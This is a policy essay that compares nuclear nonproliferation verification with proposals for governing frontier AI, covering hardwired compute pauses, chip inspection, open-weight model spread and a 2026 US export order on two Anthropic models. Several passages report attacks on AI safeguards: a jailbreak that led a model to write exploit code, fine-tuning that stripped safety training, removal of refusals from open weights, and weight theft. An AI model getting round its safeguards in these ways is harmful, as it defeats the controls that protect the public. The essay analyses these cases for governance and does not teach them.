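In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that instead proposes changing what new chips can do, so that inspectors no longer have to watch each one so closely. Three of them, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarise the idea in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint.

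Training a model requires calculating how to change each of its weights, while running it leaves them unchanged. The proposed "inference-only" chips would restrict the operations that training needs and perform the others quickly. The strictest kind would have an approved model's weights built into its circuits. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because new models soon replace the ones they contain, a drawback that would matter much less during a pause.

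Under this "hardwired pause", the United States and China would agree to stop producing chips that can train frontier models. Governments would register the existing chips and check that nobody used them to train frontier models, while factories switched to making inference-only chips. The old chips would then go out of service, except for some in internationally governed centres for declared scientific research. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more.

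The researchers argue that serious cheating would be hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The researchers say that going significantly beyond that model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the cheater would have to convince others throughout that the chips were doing something else.

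The plan would also make inspection more like nuclear accountancy. Once the old chips were gone, inspectors could concentrate on a few factories, checking the chip design and testing samples from the production line. They could learn most of what they needed to know about a chip's use from its design. Barnard and colleagues had a similar hope for "denatured" reactor fuel, though not as the only safeguard.

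The switch would take years. If factories stopped making training-capable chips tomorrow, the newest ones could still be working six years later, more than halfway through a ten-year pause. Until those chips wore out, governments would depend on the checks described above, and Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still being developed. Governments could scrap the old chips early, but replacing 15 million H100-equivalents would cost about $450 billion, assuming $30,000 each.

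The researchers acknowledge other difficulties. Governments would need a fairly complete census of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. Politicians in Washington and Beijing might lose patience. Companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model after a million chips with that model fixed in them have been sold, the chips can't easily be repaired.

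How long the pause could last depends mostly on how fast training becomes more efficient, as the researchers also say. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after five years and only five after ten, so a decade-long pause would be hopeless. At 1.5-fold a year, it would still need about 5,200 after ten years. A pause would probably slow these improvements, though nobody knows by how much, because developers could no longer test methods in very large runs, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many past gains depended on scale.

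### What sixty years of inspections suggest

Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, studied arms control to find out whether problems like these were unusually hard. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers nonproliferation agreements, American-Soviet and later American-Russian weapons limits, and nuclear test bans. He found that the strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations.

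He considered rules on training AI with very large numbers of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built into the chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of secrecy, cost and missing legal authority would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. He thought the most important preparations were developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited inspection system early so that governments could expand it quickly. Nuclear inspections grew this way. The IAEA started with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

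Baker's conclusion is easy to overstate, because a system with no known failures may have missed violations, and by his own count the strongest systems faced only a few known attempts at serious ones. The conclusion also depends on preparations being made, but three years later Ansari's ratings put the chip mechanisms still years away, and governments have not set up even a small international inspectorate. Baker's estimate that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less, fits the rough sums for large data centres above.

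Andersson Sundén and his co-authors studied who carries out inspections, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many members, an international organisation provided the inspectors in 47% of cases. International organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

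They infer that a broad AI treaty would need a new organisation, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some alarms would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a state with a powerful ally. Power meters at large sites could produce nearly 500 false alarms a year, but inspecting every one would add only about a sixth as many visits as the IAEA now makes.

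A second study from the centre, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, which cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, scored highest, at 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, got 19. Wan and colleagues conclude that strong verification depends less on how dangerous the weapon is than on "political symmetry", meaning that both sides have the same reason and ability to demand it. For AI, they expect reporting duties and triggered checks to be much easier to agree on than deep access to models and training data.

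The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty allows rather than what inspectors found. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also fits the explanation badly, because it came fourth, with a score of 49, even though inspectors checked only Iran's side of the bargain. Both studies came out of a two-day workshop, so they are more useful as sources of ideas than as tests of them.

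### Who trusts the inspectors' hardware?

The location of a data centre is usually the least sensitive secret that companies and governments have to protect, since large data centres are visible from satellites. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the superpowers told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Lists of equipment are more sensitive, so Krawec would have companies send them privately to the inspecting body, as states do with the IAEA.

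The model itself is the hardest part to inspect safely. Unlike plutonium, model weights are a file that can be copied, so a leak during an inspection would spread what the treaty was meant to control. Engineers hope to solve this with "trusted execution environments", protected areas of a chip where a program can run without even the chip's owner seeing or altering it. A developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed under a limit without showing anyone the weights. But Ansari found that the versions on current AI chips did not support work spread across many chips, which every large run requires. Researchers have also repeatedly found security flaws in Intel's older version for ordinary processors.

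Each side would also have to trust the hardware. Nvidia, an American company, supplies the secret keys in its chips, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned it over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which it denied building. Americans would be just as wary of a Chinese monitoring device in an OpenAI data centre. Publishing the design of the monitoring hardware would let both sides study it, but they would also have to take apart random samples to confirm that the chips in use matched the design. Ansari cites a study of AI auditing that includes such destructive tests only in its highest level of assurance, a level the study considers not yet feasible.

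Some proposals go further and would let an outside authority switch chips off remotely if they leave an approved country or their licence expires. Ansari says the technology still requires R&D and rates its political feasibility as speculative, because few states would let a foreign power disable their computers. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone used the switch might make it more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details.

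Ansari thinks the hardware need not be impossible to break into, and recommends the IAEA's standard for seals, which is that tampering should leave traces. This is more realistic, but a broken seal would be a bigger problem on a chip than on a plutonium container. Inspectors who lose track of a container can open it and measure the contents again. If they lose track of 160,000 chips for three months, they can account for every chip afterwards and still not know what the chips computed.

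## How well did the nuclear regime work, and which layer did the work?

Nuclear inspectors have lost track of things too, and several states have built bombs despite the rules. But far fewer states have built them than governments expected in the 1960s. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In March 1963, when only the first four had them, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s.

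### How wrong were the forecasts?

Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, traces Kennedy's warning in Asterisk. A month earlier Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given the president a secret study that named eight states which might acquire weapons by 1973. This is how they turned out:

| State | Armed by 1973? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, in 1964 | Still armed |
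| Israel | Yes, around 1967 | Still armed, though it has never confirmed it |
| India | No | Tested a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | No | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Sweden, Australia, Japan, West Germany | No | Never built one |

Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, built bombs later. In total, six states have joined the first four since 1963. One of the six, South Africa, is the only state to have built its own bombs and given them up, although Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet warheads left on their territory. McNamara had expected many more states to build bombs after 1973, because he thought the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five.

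The forecast seems to have failed both because governments acted on the warning and because it was a poor forecast. Most forecasters of the time wrongly assumed that a state able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the physical ability. Canada was already a counterexample, since it had taken part in the Manhattan Project and had run a large research reactor since 1947, but never started a weapons programme. Sweden dropped its weapons plans before the NPT took effect in 1970 and before there was any trigger list, so the regime doesn't explain either country's decision.

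So the gap between 25 and nine overstates what the controls achieved. The cases where a state tried to get a bomb are better evidence about the individual layers, because they show which ones failed.

### Iraq: secret work beside inspected buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. About twice a year, inspectors checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it all in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were trying to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at secret plants elsewhere. One of their methods was an electricity-intensive process from the Manhattan Project. Suppliers had stopped watching for it because they assumed nobody would use it again.

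After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were checking and quickly make one bomb from it. The inspectors came in November and found the fuel untouched. War began in January, before the engineers had made much progress. With six months between inspections, a better-prepared team might have had time to finish a bomb.

Two layers failed in Iraq: safeguards covered only what Iraq declared, and export controls missed most of the industrial goods it bought. Other governments learned the extent of its nuclear programme only because Iraq lost a war and the Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. This discovery led to both the dual-use list and the Additional Protocol.

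Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that this attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined and secret weapons programme. If she is right, the bombing removed a reactor that inspectors could have watched and led to enrichment plants they didn't know about.

Inspectors went back to Iraq in late 2002, with better tools and broad powers. In March 2003 they reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and found no such programme. The inspectors had been right, but the governments that had demanded inspections did not act on their findings.

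### The Khan network and Libya: a failure of export controls

A. Q. Khan's centrifuges made Pakistan a nuclear power. From the late 1980s, he and a group of foreign businessmen also sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They spread the work over firms in several countries, some of them outside the NSG, so that each order looked like ordinary industrial trade and export officials saw only parts of the operation. Libya was a member of the NPT with a safeguards agreement, but the inspectors working under that agreement did not know about the purchases either.

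American and British intelligence agencies exposed the network. They had followed it for years, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya was already negotiating in secret with both governments. Years of sanctions over its support for terrorism had given it a strong reason to settle, and that December it gave up its programme.

Libya bought equipment on a large scale and owned documents on weapon design, but it enriched almost no uranium because it lacked the engineers to make the machines work. The difficulty of producing fissile material therefore still protected other countries after the controls on equipment failed.

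In 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, and the NSG adopted its catch-all clause. Pakistan pardoned Khan and never let foreign investigators question him. Khan's network had traded for more than fifteen years, and two of its three known state customers, Iran and North Korea, went on to run centrifuge plants. Robichaud's claim in Asterisk that the export rules held up surprisingly well even against this network is therefore too generous.

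### North Korea: detected in 1992, armed by 2006

North Korea let inspectors in for the first time in 1992 and declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Within months, the inspectors found that this declaration was false. Their samples from the equipment and waste showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it might have had kilograms of it.

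IAEA inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected hidden waste, and North Korea refused. The IAEA reported this to the Security Council in April 1993. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the frozen plants for eight years.

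The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea removed the seals, sent the inspectors home and left the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw at three months' notice. It then reprocessed about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been under IAEA seal and contained at least three significant quantities of plutonium. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

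The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test. Russia and China supported further rounds until 2017, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Governments still haven't agreed on a penalty for a state that leaves the treaty after breaking it.

No state is known to have built a bomb from material that IAEA inspectors were still tracking, which is the best evidence for material accountancy. North Korea evaded accountancy by ending inspections before it built a bomb.

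### Iran: a well-measured stock that inspectors can no longer find

Iran combines all these problems. It bought its first centrifuge technology from the Khan network and hid an enrichment plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Sanctions led to an agreement in 2015 that capped enrichment at 3.67% and gave inspectors wider access. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60% and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

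Inspectors could still measure what Iran was making. Before June 2025 they were in its facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that they had verified 98% of the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that Iran held on 13 June 2025, and estimated the rest from operating records.

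A stock like that leaves little warning time. By the formula for separative work, enriching 60% uranium to make one significant quantity at 93% takes about 140 SWU. The thousand centrifuges could do this in about ten days, compared with 13 months starting from natural uranium. The state would then need more time to make the metal and the weapon.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

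Inspectors never fully regained access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By mid-November inspectors had made 11 visits, all to undamaged facilities. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a longer war.

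The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) shows that inspectors could see little of Iran's nuclear program by June. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but since the February attacks inspectors had visited only the site of the Bushehr power plant. They did not know how large the uranium stock was or where it was. They also had no current figure for Iran's centrifuges, because they had been shut out of the workshops that make them since 2021. In February, satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attack, so the agency never learned exactly where it was. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about that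 plant, according to a confidential report that Reuters saw.

The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which both have a Council veto, voted against. An analyst quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the step "an exercise in futility". UN sanctions had already returned a year earlier.

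By the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, inspectors had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, though the goal is to check it every month. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the meeting. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said he can't rule out diversion.

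Iran replies that it can't be expected to open its sites to inspectors while under threat of attack. It points out that military action has twice followed an IAEA finding, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The American government has also offered $20 million for information about the programme, which Iran says could tempt inspectors into spying. The IAEA answers that nothing in the safeguards agreement lets a state suspend it. The agency has the stronger legal case, but other governments deciding how much to show inspectors will have noticed that military action followed the agency's findings.

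It is too early to say whether the bombing worked. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites Iranian officials who say the country no longer enriches uranium because of the damage. If that is true and no hidden plant exists, the attacks closed the chokepoint again for a time. But the association thinks Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium probably survived, and the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of it, nearly five significant quantities, remain at one site. The attacks removed much of Iran's ability to enrich, but they also led to the loss of the inspections that would show whether it was starting again.

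### Why most states that could build a bomb did not

All four governments wanted at least the option of a bomb, while most others didn't try to get one. The safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) divides the tools against proliferation into those that address capabilities and those that address incentives. Fissile material controls address capabilities, and scholars disagree about how much of the result these controls explain.

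Japan's lack of nuclear weapons is the hardest to explain by the chokepoint alone. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants, and it holds about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, more than a thousand significant quantities. Inspectors would probably notice if Japan diverted some to weapons, but they could not stop it. According to Asterisk, about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. Robichaud concludes that there are so few nuclear powers mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of having the bomb and decided against it.

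He gives four reasons. First, the United States extended its nuclear umbrella to allies that gave up the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its own allies. Second, inspections and export rules made a weapons programme slower, more expensive and riskier. Third, sanctions and the threat of force further discouraged states from pursuing one. Fourth, a norm developed against acquiring nuclear weapons, and regional treaties let neighbours reassure each other. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the first of these treaties.

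Robichaud suspects the norm mattered most. It is also the hardest of the four to measure, because a government with no use for a bomb behaves just like one that thinks bombs are wrong. South Korea is a partial test, because most South Koreans have told pollsters for years that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, and it still has none. Its alliance with the United States probably explains that better than a norm does.

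South Korea and Taiwan also show how the two kinds of tool worked together. Both pursued a bomb in the 1970s and needed a reprocessing plant, which took years and foreign help, so American officials had time to find out. Washington then threatened to withdraw its support. South Korea cancelled its order for a French plant in 1976. Taiwan promised to stop but quietly continued, and it shut down its research reactor in 1988 after a senior scientist defected to the United States with the details of the program. The threats might have come too late if either country could have simply bought plutonium, and they might not have worked at all if the two countries hadn't needed American protection.

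### What the statistics show

Several political scientists have tested these explanations on data for many countries. They disagree over what kind of foreign help leads to bombs.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig compared states that received "sensitive" nuclear assistance with similar states that did not, and found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Sensitive assistance means help with weapon design, transfers of weapons-grade material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Examples include Soviet help to China, French help to Israel and Chinese help to Pakistan. In a later book, *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), he found that suppliers tended to help countries with which they shared an enemy. On this evidence, suppliers are right to guard enrichment and reprocessing most closely, but a group of suppliers can restrict such help only as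 far as its members' political interests allow.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) compiled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states which received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat. If so, even the trade that the NPT encourages carries a risk. Kroenig disputed this and argued that the danger came from sensitive help.

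In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argues that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but also attract attention, and that dependence on foreign fuel and technology gives these states more to lose from sanctions.

Miller's earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), is the most relevant to enforcement. It uses data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions rarely stopped weapons programmes already under way. But after American laws of the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, states that depended on the United States became less likely to start a programme.

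This success is easy to miss. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 16 of them. The other four go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. Anyone who counts only the imposed sanctions will see four failures and miss the 16 cases where the threat worked. The argument also explains why the hard cases since then have been countries like North Korea and Libya, which had little to lose from US sanctions.

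*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain the regime as a bargain between the superpowers, and compares the model with the historical record. Each superpower had reasons to keep nuclear weapons from smaller states, including its own allies, but enforcement was burdensome, and a state under pressure from one superpower could turn to the other. By working together, the two removed that option. The model fits the negotiations of the 1960s, when the two Cold War rivals jointly drafted most of the NPT. It also suggests that enforcement will weaken when the great powers are more interested in obstructing each other than in cooperating, as the votes on Iran and North Korea show.

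These results are less firm than the size of the datasets suggests. Only ten states have ever built a bomb, so a few cases can change the answer. Governments that want a weapon also seek help, so it is hard to tell whether the help caused the programme. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested the variables that earlier studies had proposed and found that most did not hold up well across different statistical models. They also did little to predict which states would seek a bomb. Kroenig's finding that help with enrichment and reprocessing matters is plausible mainly because the physics and the case histories support it.

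### The third failed Review Conference

About every five years, the members of the NPT meet to review how it is working and try to agree unanimously on a final document. In May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed to agree for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that delegates from 130 states took part, and that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft to a decision because he saw no consensus.

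The main obstacle to agreement was a sentence that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities was no longer in the text. In 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied.

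Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of a single regional dispute preventing agreement at each conference, and recommends that these meetings stop focusing on such disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) finds this failure different from the last one. Only Russia blocked agreement in 2022, but this time several countries were ready to do so and the five recognised weapon states were divided. Viet's account partly supports both views, since he called the Iran sentence a very important reason for the failure but said other sections had also caused difficulties.

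Even if the talks had produced an agreement, it might not have meant much. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators had already removed any expression of concern about North Korea's programme from the draft and had dropped a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, the last one limiting their arsenals, expired in February. The two countries own about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads.

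The failure doesn't change anyone's legal obligations. Members made the NPT permanent in 1995, and inspections and export controls don't depend on a final document. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without one, and such failures are a poor guide to what comes next. The decade after the 1990 failure was the regime's most productive. France, China and South Africa joined the treaty, Ukraine gave up its warheads, and governments adopted the dual-use list and the Additional Protocol.

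Three review conferences in a row without consensus are harder to dismiss. The last consensus was in 2010. Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment is calmer. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), he describes the treaty as "not broken, but bent" and takes some comfort that members still regard it as essential. He blames growing discord among Russia, the United States and China. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

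The conference does show a weakness in enforcement, because the governments that could not agree on a sentence about Iran would also have to agree on any Security Council action against it.

### What the chokepoint bought

Because fissile material takes years to make, other governments usually found out before a state had a bomb. What they did then varied a great deal:

| State | When outsiders had clear warning | What they did | First bomb |
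|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1970s, and again by 1988 | The United States used its position as protector to make it stop | None |
| Pakistan | Late 1970s | The United States cut aid in 1979, then restored it in 1981 to secure help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan | 1980s |
| Iraq | Little before 1991 | A war fought for other reasons exposed the programme | None |
| North Korea | 1992 | A deal froze plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed | By 2006 |
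| Libya | By 2003 | Britain and the United States seized equipment and negotiated | None |
| Iran | 2002 | Sanctions, the 2015 agreement, then military attacks | None known |

The phrase "one decisive chokepoint" describes fairly well how bombs are made, since every nuclear power had to get past it and Libya failed there even with the equipment in its warehouses. It does much less to explain why so few states have the bomb. Other countries had 14 years to respond between North Korea's first false declaration and its first test, and several years to respond to Pakistan's program. In both cases the governments with the most influence had other priorities. The United States wanted Pakistan as an ally against the Soviet Union, and China wanted to avoid a North Korean collapse on its border.

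The chokepoint also protects less as time passes. A state that has enriched uranium to 60% is already past most of the delay the chokepoint imposes. Inspectors can then only give warning, and only while the state lets them in. For states that never sought a bomb, or stopped early, the decision usually depended on what they would lose by pursuing one and who would defend them. Export controls and inspections gave other governments a chance to dissuade a state before it had a bomb, but succeeding took an ally or adversary with something to offer or withhold.

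## Where does the comparison break down?

Nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons because even a state that had stolen a bomb design still had to make the fissile material. Soviet spies sent Moscow a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union could not test its copy until August 1949, when it had enough plutonium of its own. Anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product at once. Critics of the nuclear comparison raise four other objections: there is no agreed threshold for dangerous AI, private companies lead its development, the technology moves much faster than diplomacy, and governments disagree about the danger. Some of these objections rule out much less of the nuclear model than the critics suppose.

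### One file can supply everyone

Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. Copying a model takes no further training, while each additional bomb requires more uranium or plutonium. Size is not much of an obstacle to copying. ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, which reports on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, mentions an Alibaba model with 2.4 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.4 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in 32 minutes. About 30 H100s could hold the model in memory, compared with 160,000 for the example training run.

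Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer of such an "open-weight" model can no longer monitor every user, ban the dangerous ones, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Users can also remove any refusals the developer trained into it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which ten specially written training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model was closed, but customers could adjust it through OpenAI's own service, so keeping the weights private is not a complete defence.

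How long open models take to catch up with closed ones depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, some for general capability and some for particular skills. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

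| Source | Date | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

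These lags are shorter than a shortage of chips alone would produce. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, and most of the best open models are Chinese. If the largest Chinese training runs were also about one-fifth the size of the largest American ones, Chinese developers would need about 18 months to match a current American model at the threefold rate of improvement. National totals are only a rough guide to the size of single runs, but another kind of copying may explain part of the difference. In "distillation", a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without access to the rival's weights. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

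The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asia and stronger defences against distillation, and gives an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. If that happens, controls on inputs will have helped to delay copies of the product too. Nine months is still far less than the four years Moscow needed to build a bomb with a stolen design.

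Closed weights can leak too. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described 38 ways to steal weights and judged that protecting them from the most capable states would take years of further investment. When Anthropic strengthened its security in 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop a state that targeted the company specifically. One measure limits how fast data can leave the servers. At, say, 10 megabits a second, a thief would need 22 days to copy a 2.4-terabyte file of weights, which gives the company time to notice.

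Most of what nuclear inspectors do once material exists would not work for AI, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Nobody can reliably count the copies or be sure of recovering them all. Controls on who can train a model can still work, because someone has to train it before anyone can copy it. Guards and vaults like those used for nuclear material matter even more for AI, because one theft is enough to lose control of a model.

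Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* partly defends the nuclear comparison for this reason. It accepts that governments can't recall published weights and proposes governing the chips that run them, through an international body somewhat like the IAEA. Chips would have to provide proof of what they were running and limit the computation available to anything they could not verify. This might work for a model that needs 30 H100s, but it would miss smaller models on ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

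### Two models go offline

In June 2026 the US government tried to control a finished product directly. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

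The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. Anthropic later tested other models, including weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says they could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether third parties checked Amazon's claims.

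On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the commerce secretary said the company had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models and to report malicious activity.

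The order stopped access faster than any chip control. The company took two models offline worldwide the day the letter arrived, because it controlled the servers that held the weights. No nuclear supplier can switch off a centrifuge it has already sold. But the order could not have recalled an open-weight model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open-weight models have so far escaped American export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Control over the product therefore reaches only companies within a government's jurisdiction, and loses much of its value once open models catch up.

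The order also depended on an unsettled definition of an export. When a customer abroad sends a question to an American server, only the answer crosses the border, not the model's weights. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users never receive its weights or code, and that the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count. The government would most likely reply that enough answers can transfer some of the model's ability, a process called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the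 department had exceeded its authority.

### Weapons grade has no AI equivalent

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. The same AI system that helps scientists make a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate the contrast when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France makes reactor fuel from the plutonium it separates this way. Röhrlich replies that officials had to negotiate the nuclear lines, such as the 20% limit on enrichment, because the technology itself did not determine them.

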